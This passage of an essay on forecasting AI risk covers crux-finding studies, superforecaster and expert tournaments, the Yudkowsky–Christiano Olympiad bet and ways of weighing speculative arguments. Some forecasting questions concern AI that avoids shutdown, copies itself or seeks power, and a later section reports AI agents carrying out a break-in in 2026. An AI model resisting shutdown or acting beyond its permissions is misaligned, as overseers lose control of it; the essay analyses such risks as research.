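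The Institute uses logarithms instead of squared errors. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, explain that many forecasters' estimates are close to zero, and that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Squared error treats the first move as negligible. The Institute's version is

value of information = *c* × *D*(*h*, *r*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*l*, *r*)

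where *D*(*q*, *r*) = *q* × ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)) measures how far an estimate has moved from *r* to *q*. Dividing by the value of an oracle's answer again gives a share of perfect information. For the warning sign, that share is about 14%.

The second measure, *value of discrimination*, is the size of two people's disagreement now minus the size they should expect once they know the answer, so a positive value means they should expect to disagree less. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement. The pair's question is such a good crux because they already agree on how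 the transformation would affect the risk of extinction and disagree only about whether it will happen.

### Asking experts for better questions

Forecasting websites already carry hundreds of questions about AI, but people mostly choose these questions because they are interesting in themselves. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find more informative ones by interviewing 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. A *conditional tree* is a diagram whose branches are possible events, each marked with the probability of some final outcome if that event happens. In interviews of about an hour, the researchers asked each person how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot, usually one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070.

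The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction from AI very unlikely, spent about a minute on each. The team used these quick forecasts and other ratings to choose a shorter list, on which the superforecasters spent much longer. They also rated popular questions from two forecasting websites. The table shows the five highest-scoring interview questions and the best of the popular ones.

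| Question | Resolves by | Share of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the world's response has not reduced the danger | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
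| Experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% |
| Popular question: OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | 2027 | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but there were so few raters that the difference could be due to chance. Two popular questions, on whether AI will make films and whether a language model will play chess well, scored 0.00%.

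The ranking at the top of the table is fragile because the second question's score comes mainly from one superforecaster. This person thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question provided 25% of perfect information for that person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. Without that person's answer, the ratio of nine would fall to roughly six.

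The advantage also comes partly from filtering. McCaslin and colleagues included two interview questions chosen at random from those that had done badly in the first round. These two questions scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the popular questions. Interviews with experts seem to produce a few good questions among many ordinary ones, so someone still has to rate them all.

All of these scores depend on people's guesses about how they would change their minds, and those guesses may be inaccurate. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.25% to 0.94% between July 2023 and early 2024, because two of them roughly quadrupled theirs. They expected most of the events they were rating to change their estimates by less than the change over those few months.

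Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions. For them, questions about 2030 provided an average of 0.63% of perfect information, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 and 2070. The most informative question, at 14.7%, was whether the world will still lack an AI that is both generally capable and aligned in 2070, but an answer that late is of little use to anyone deciding on precautions now.

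### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Institute had the two sides look for cruxes together. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views agree in advance on what evidence would shift each person's view. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI, all specialists recommended by the funder or its wider community, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued online and in about 35 moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views.

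The median concerned participant initially estimated a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and ended at 20%. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of anything a sceptic had said.

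Each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lack of movement in their views. Scholars who work with their opponents to test rival theories also tend to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had experimental results to consider, whereas the people arguing about AI had only arguments and forecasts.

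Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and tested the most promising. The table shows five that resolve by 2030, with the share of perfect information each would provide to the median member of each group.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two great powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
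| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. That may be sensible, because trusted colleagues would presumably have a reason for changing their minds. But such a change is an unhelpful crux, because it doesn't specify the reason, so nobody can look for the evidence.

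The other answers suggest what each side is unsure about. The concerned participants' median estimate would fall to 2% if experts of their own choosing endorsed a theoretical solution to alignment, while the sceptics' median would not change. Many sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, so they cared more about lethal technologies. Several popular topics were useless to the median member of both groups, including whether American economic growth averages 4% a year and whether the government requires testing before AI systems are released.

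Some questions were more informative for individual participants. Each person's best crux gave the median concerned participant 5.3% of perfect information and the median sceptic 9.5%. The optimizer's curse probably inflates these figures, because the researchers picked each best crux using that person's rough estimates for more than thirty questions. The METR question shows how rough the estimates were. Participants answered it twice with slightly different wording, first in about ten minutes and then in about an hour. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk after a positive finding rose from 0.25% to 1%.

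### Why one question rarely settles the matter

The METR question reduced the disagreement between the two sides more than any other. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. But its effect was small, as illustrated by the middle pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
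|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk after a positive finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if there is none | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of their odds, a compromise between their two forecasts, gives a chance of about 22% for a positive finding. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the Institute's logarithmic scale, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement, which the Institute converts into 1.22 points, slightly more than the reduction calculated above.

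Even that small gain depends on whose forecast we use. If we use Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, since otherwise they should change it now. Yael therefore expects the test, on average, to leave her estimate where it is, and Blake's estimate barely changes whatever the result. The gap is expected to shrink only because Blake thinks a positive finding is less likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael to be reassured.

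This rule limits sceptics more than worried people. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 0.4% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 25%, because 0.4% of 25% is 0.1%. Someone at 25% could consistently give almost a three-in-four chance to ending up near zero. So if a near-term question closes the gap, it will probably do so by reassuring the worried side. The concerned participants did not expect much reassurance by 2030. Their median estimate will fall only to about 23% if METR finds nothing.

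The Forecasting Research Institute gives another reason in its summary of the project: if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, people would already disagree less. This isn't logically necessary, since Alice and Bob disagree sharply and one question would settle almost all of their disagreement. But they can keep disagreeing this way only if they expect very different things in the next few years, the period about which people share the most evidence. Once they noticed that their disagreement depended on the economy in 2030, they would compare their evidence about it, and their forecasts would probably move closer.

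Some large differences about the near future remained after eight weeks of argument. The median concerned participant gave the METR finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. But the question did little to narrow the long-run disagreement, because the two sides also disagreed about what the finding would mean. If it occurred, the median long-run forecast would be 25% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics. One sceptic pointed out that an AI system might only barely have the three abilities, and that people would respond by improving their safeguards. Some concerned participants would be reassured, because a finding by 2030 would show that the tests worked in time. Stricter wording might remove some of these differences, but it would also make the event less likely.

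The answers to several questions together can change a forecast more than the answer to one. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about every combination of answers to four of their best questions. On average, they would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 10.7 if all four events happened and cut it to about a third if none did. But warning signs tend to occur together, so four answers provide less than four times as much information as one.

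The two sides may also disagree mainly about timing. Both were about 90% confident that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the concerned participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a bad outcome within the next thousand years, when the question included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery. Some of this agreement comes from counting more kinds of disaster rather than from allowing more time, so it does not show that the sceptics expect extinction eventually. Still, a sceptic who expects the danger centuries from now would learn little about it from what happens by 2030. A better crux for that person might be how quickly AI gains power once it can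 outthink people, but nobody can observe that yet.

### Views said to predict only the end

Some people say their theory predicts how things will end but not what will happen first. Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for expecting disaster from AI is the best-known example. Richard Ngo pressed him on this in conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2021.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to solve the hardest problems must be very good at finding plans for achieving a chosen result, and that any such system is dangerous by default. He thought this followed from a deep theory of how goal-directed reasoning works. He compared people who hope for an exception to inventors of perpetual motion machines. Someone who understands thermodynamics doesn't need to find the faulty part to know that the machine will fail.

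Ngo answered that scientists trust theories like thermodynamics because those theories have made surprising predictions that came true. He asked what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted. Without successful predictions, it is hard to tell a deep theory from an attractive idea that someone has stretched too far. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to pass on his understanding except through exercises, such as working out how to extract money from an agent whose choices break the rules of rational decision-making.

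Yudkowsky is right that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting a single move. But we are confident about the grandmaster because we have seen thousands of such games, and nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. The exercises may teach someone how an ideal reasoner would behave, but we still need to test the separate claim that the AI systems companies build will behave that way.

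Demanding a prediction can also produce a bad test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* notes that when an experiment bears directly on one theory of consciousness, supporters of other theories may need extra assumptions to predict anything, and so have little confidence in their predictions. If researchers insist on a test for which every theory makes a prediction, they may end up testing something peripheral. If Yudkowsky had named a benchmark score for 2025 to satisfy Ngo, a wrong guess would have been only weak evidence against his central argument.

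Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary debated the concerned participants' reliance on long theoretical arguments, to which the sceptics gave less weight. One reader suggested that the concerned participants had no choice, because anyone who expects a break with history must explain why the future will differ from the past. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. That reader took the argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records as a strong sign that it was not good enough. The failure is some evidence against the argument, but the sceptics' records come from short-range questions, and the participants were chosen because they disagreed.

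If a theory gives the same probabilities as its rivals to everything that happens before the end, each of those events has a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who gave Yudkowsky's view 10% in 2021 should then still give it about 10%, since survival is only slight evidence against it. But its supporters must then make the same forecasts as everyone else. If they answer 50% to every question because their theory does not address it, while rivals give 80% to what happens, each question favors the rivals by a likelihood ratio of 1.6. After five independent questions, the combined ratio exceeds 10.

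A view that makes no short-term predictions can still deserve weight for other reasons, for instance because critics have failed to find a flaw in its arguments or because the person making them has been reliable on related questions. But it shouldn't gain weight when a frightening new system appears. Supporters who count that system as confirmation are saying that their theory made it more likely than rival theories did. In that case the theory does make short-term predictions, and they should be able to write down the next few in advance.

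## What resolved predictions have shown about long-run views

In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made short-term predictions and estimated extinction risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

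### Who was right about AI progress

Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best secondary school students, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

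| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

The four results are not independent, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong about all of them. The combined ratio would be about 65 if they were independent, and only between about 2 and 4 if the tests all measured the same thing. The true ratio is somewhere between these extremes, so the results favour the experts' picture of AI progress, but by an uncertain amount.

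The experts were surprised too. On average, they had given these outcomes only a one-in-four chance. Working on AI does not prevent such mistakes. In a post quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the researcher who announced OpenAI's Olympiad result recalled that in 2021 he had expected AI to score 30% on MATH by July 2025 and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more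 accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field.

### Accuracy across all the questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. These records are a good reason to prefer either group to a random member of the public, but they don't help in choosing between the two.

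Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. But neither rule can predict a break with the past, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI will cause one.

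The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Weak evidence suggests the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Most participants tended to underestimate AI, and taking the median could not remove that tendency.

The Institute also divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero. However, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship, because accuracy varied little between participants, luck has a large effect on 38 answers, and the questions covered many subjects besides AI. The result therefore does not support the claim that the best forecasters have shown people who worry about these risks to be either right or wrong.

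The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1.

### The Olympiad disagreement

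In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the same Olympiad milestone. Their larger dispute was about how suddenly AI will transform the world. Yudkowsky thought there would likely be a *hard takeoff*, in which AI quickly goes from modest to overwhelming abilities. Christiano gave that a 30% chance and thought the economy would more likely speed up visibly first.

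*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records forecasts by Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests.

Christiano said beforehand how he would change his mind. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% (a likelihood ratio of 2), and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% (a ratio of about 2.3). He would also grant Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Without a gold medal, the odds would shift in Christiano's favour by a factor of only about 1.1 (92/84). If an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest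 problems, he would change his views in the same direction as for a gold medal, but by less.

The outcome was close to that last case. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both had failed on the sixth. The sixth was the hardest problem under Christiano's rule. Christiano accepted that the gold-medal prediction had come true.

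The choice of problems helped the machines. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the coach of the American team rated five of the problems as easy to medium. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many at that level. Christiano had allowed for this kind of luck, reasoning that at least one of four contests would probably suit a machine. But he had expected a specialised theorem-proving program to benefit, and the winners were language models that wrote ordinary proofs.

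Christiano attributed his low forecast only partly to bad luck. Before the result, he wrote on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that AI's progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and that Yudkowsky had picked the claim Yudkowsky most disagreed with. This selection limits what an observer can infer about Christiano's other views, because an opponent who can choose which of someone's hundred opinions to bet on will probably choose one of the weakest.

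An observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally, and who gave Yudkowsky the full bit of evidence, would now trust him over Christiano by 2 to 1. Christiano later thought this was too much, because neither of them had considered the question carefully. One commenter proposed a ratio of about 1.05 to 1, which would move the observer only from 50% to 51%.

The result is better evidence about how fast AI improves than about how suddenly. Google's earlier system had solved four of six problems in 2024. In May 2025 a newer one solved an American olympiad problem harder than any of the five, so gold was a small further step. Christiano had also warned that the bet was weak evidence on whether progress is smooth in areas that attract heavy investment, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

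The two men had looked for a better test without success. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

### How expectations have moved since 2025

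The Forecasting Research Institute now runs regular surveys of the same people, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists used a scale on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

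| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half in nine months, whereas four months of argument in the 2022 tournament had hardly changed anyone's view of extinction risk. New AI systems may have been more persuasive than arguments, though a question about importance is also less contentious than one about extinction. About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

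Superforecasters also no longer expect slower progress than experts do. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. They expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

Panelists also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast and covered about 84% of the rise in the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

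Some earlier LEAP forecasts underestimated progress by more. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

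The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is another example. In August and September 2025, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. The proof came in November 2026, and the community behind the proof-checking software Lean confirmed it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) says that many panelists with low forecasts cited a rule requiring at least two years between a solution's publication and the award of the prize. Someone who gave 2% for that reason may have had an accurate view of what AI can do.

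These examples also exaggerate how often forecasters are too cautious. If people predict that something will happen by 2030, an early success can prove them right in 2026, but nobody can prove them wrong until 2030 is over. The first results therefore tend to be the surprisingly fast ones. The tournament's benchmark questions avoid this problem because they had fixed dates, and forecasters still clearly underestimated progress on them. But some forecasters have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027* predicted faster AI progress in 2025 than actually occurred.

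### Whether the events of 2026 have settled anything

Dramatic events often fail to match the wording of a forecasting question. In a LEAP survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the suspension did not count, because the models had already been released.

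The same difficulty arises with the cruxes that sceptics and concerned participants chose in 2023. Their best crux was whether an evaluator would report by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI carried out a break-in, which METR investigated the next month. The break-in resembles what the crux describes, but it does not resolve the crux because it does not establish all three abilities.

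METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic was strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's August model, but it doesn't resolve that crux either, because it concerns the speed of research. An observer can still treat the break-in as evidence about AI risk, but neither side wrote down a probability for that particular event, so the observer has to judge how much more probable it was on one side's view than on the other's.

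Further surveys will produce few quick answers about the long run. The LEAP survey of June and July 2026, described in the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, mostly asked about benefits in 2030 or later, such as life expectancy in 2100.

### What a good record can justify

Even an excellent forecasting record might be little evidence that someone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters give different answers on only 1% of questions.

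On those questions, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by the square of the error, which averages about 0.00003. Averaged over all questions, the difference is about 0.0000003. Luck affects scores so much more that each forecaster would need to answer around a trillion questions for the better one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. With a logarithmic score, each would need to answer around a hundred million.

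Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect such overestimates, but their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out. About 80,000 questions would then be enough with the Brier score, including some 800 about events with a chance below 1%. That total is still far more than anyone answers, but a tournament could use only questions about rare events. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that would be strong evidence of overestimation, because correct forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

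Such a tournament would still not show whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record shouldn't persuade anyone, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting an alien landing.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates of rare risks upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a number near the top of one's range seems safer. Suppose someone thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but stating the average, about 3.4%, gives the best expected score. However, a person who gives those three values equal weight does believe that the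 overall chance is 3.4%, which weakens this objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor would nevertheless trust superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk more than AI experts', to the extent that they trust either, because past research found that specialists forecast worse. The tournament's results give little support to that preference, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

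A good record justifies more trust on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that someone who has predicted several AI milestones well will probably do well on the next ones. They are more doubtful about drawing broader conclusions from test scores, since they think exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers. By that standard, the experts' better forecasts on MATH and MMLU are weak evidence of whether people will keep control of AI.

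A poor record of predicting AI progress can still count against a low estimate of the risk if that estimate depends on slow progress. The LEAP experts' median probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. In a simplified case with only these two scenarios, a forecaster who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If several surprising results persuade them that rapid progress is 60% likely, their estimate should rise to 6.8%.

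The survey after the tournament suggests that a superforecaster who now accepts that extremely powerful AI is coming might reasonably raise their estimate from about 0.2% to about 1%. The experts' median under the same assumption was six times as high, and no prediction resolved so far shows which group is right about the remaining difference.

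## Weighing several perspectives and limiting the influence of each

People who fund or regulate AI have to act before they know who is right about the risk. In 2014 Holden Karnofsky contrasted two ways of making such decisions in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. In *sequence thinking*, a person breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion the guesses lead to together. In *cluster thinking*, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports, and weighs those conclusions against one another. A perspective can be an elaborate model or a rule as crude as "plans like this usually fail".

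Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for both. They divide the space charity's figure by a total of 8,000 to account for speculation, weak organisation, expert opinion and track record, but still prefer that charity because the value of colonising space is so large. A cluster thinker uses the same information and picks the vaccines. They treat the calculation as one uncertain point for the space charity, while the quality of the organisation, expert opinion and track record are more reliable and all favour vaccination.

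The weight of a perspective depends on its *robustness*, roughly the chance that its conclusion would survive if the person holding it knew more or thought better. Karnofsky "sandboxes" perspectives that lack robustness, meaning he limits their influence, so a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. He also asks for more robustness when an argument recommends something strange.

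### A thousandfold claim

Suppose a foundation can give a million dollars to either an AI safety project or a malaria charity. It considers the choice from five perspectives, each of which implies that the project is worth some multiple of the charity. The figures are invented, and more robust perspectives get more weight.

| Perspective | Project's value (charity = 1) | Weight | Added to expected value | Added to capped vote |
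|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of guesses about preventing extinction | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | +0.10 |
| Opinion of outside experts | 2 | 20% | 0.40 | +0.06 |
| Record of similar projects | 1/2 | 30% | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| Quality of the organisation | 1/2 | 25% | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Benefits within five years | 1/5 | 15% | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | 100.7 | −0.11 |

A plain expected value calculation treats each weight as the probability that the perspective is correct. The project then looks about a hundred times as good as the charity, almost entirely because of the first row. The charity would come out ahead only if the foundation cut that row's weight from 10% to less than one in 4,600.

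In the capped vote, the project gains one point for each factor of ten by which it is ahead of the charity under a given perspective, and loses one for each factor of ten by which it is behind. A factor of two is worth 0.3 points. The foundation caps each perspective's score at one point in either direction, multiplies it by that perspective's weight, and adds up the results. The total is negative, so the money goes to the charity.

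If the chain of guesses had valued the project at only twice the charity, both methods would have favored the charity. Above about three times, expected value favors the project, but the capped vote still favors the charity, even at a million times. The capped vote would favor the project only if the chain were robust enough to deserve a weight of about 19% instead of 10%.

### Why Karnofsky uses both styles

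A single bad estimate can undermine an argument that depends on many uncertain steps. Karnofsky's example is Robin Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival, which rests on ten propositions that Hanson considers 50% to 80% likely. If one of them really has only a one in 100,000 chance of being true, or if Hanson has missed an unlikely condition, the conclusion fails. Karnofsky thinks such mistakes usually make unusual actions look better than they are.

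He also argues that successful forecasting systems combine several models and don't let one dominate. If one model in such a system differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the designers would suspect a coding error. His argument fits the evidence that the median of many forecasts is more accurate than individual forecasters. But that evidence comes from questions with known answers, and it supports combining views more clearly than it supports any particular limit on each view's influence.

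Karnofsky's most persuasive argument concerns people who know their judgement is impaired. A drunk person who finds a good reason to jump from a height shouldn't try to work out how much to discount it, because they would be relying on the same impaired judgement. A fixed limit on what any clever argument can justify is safer. He thinks nearly everyone needs some of this protection, and that it makes it harder to excuse clear, immediate harm with a vast speculative benefit.

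Karnofsky nevertheless believes the world needs more sequence thinking. Other people can inspect an explicit chain of reasoning and dispute its steps, and it can lead to conclusions that deference to convention and expert opinion would have suppressed. He at first resisted arguments about global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, but later decided that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realised. He therefore prefers sequence thinking for generating and investigating ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice between options. When a calculation is robust enough, as in much of engineering, the two styles give the same answer.

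He makes an exception for some bets on new ideas. When he helped start GiveWell, he expected many of its ideas to be wrong, but thought acting on them publicly would expose the errors and improve the ideas.

### A formula for robustness

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried to make this precise. Suppose model *i* gives an action the value *e*ᵢ, and *u*ᵢ is the standard deviation of the value it would give after someone had corrected its flaws. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then

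combined value = Σ(*e*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ²) / Σ(1/*u*ᵢ²)

With two models, one of them a baseline, this is the same as the shrinkage formula, so a claim whose uncertainty is as large as its value has little effect on the result. But suppose ordinary experience gives a donation a value of 1 with an uncertainty of 1, and a speculative model gives it a value of a billion with an uncertainty of only 1,000. The combined value is about 1,001. The formula limits extreme claims only when their uncertainty grows with their size.

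Someone who hears that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives may give this a probability of one in a million, to avoid seeming overconfident, and so arrive at 10⁴⁴ expected lives saved. The person started with no idea and ended up certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky would say that the estimate should hardly change what the person believed before, because it could so easily have been almost anything.

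Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, tested the formula on two models in the comments on the GiveWell post. The first model estimates a value of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and the second estimates 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The formula returns 1,089. Beckstead thought the second model should dominate, since it implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. Karnofsky defended the result because the first model is even more confident. Neither answer is satisfactory. Both models practically exclude 1,089, which is about nine standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gave better advice in the same discussion. He said that when two confident models disagree so badly, one of them is probably badly wrong, and their assumptions should be re-examined.

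### Averaging models and forecasts

*Bayesian model averaging*, a standard statistical method for combining models, weights each model's prediction by the probability that the model is true, given the data. It does not cap any model's weight. The foundation's expected-value calculation has the same form, except that the foundation guessed the weights.

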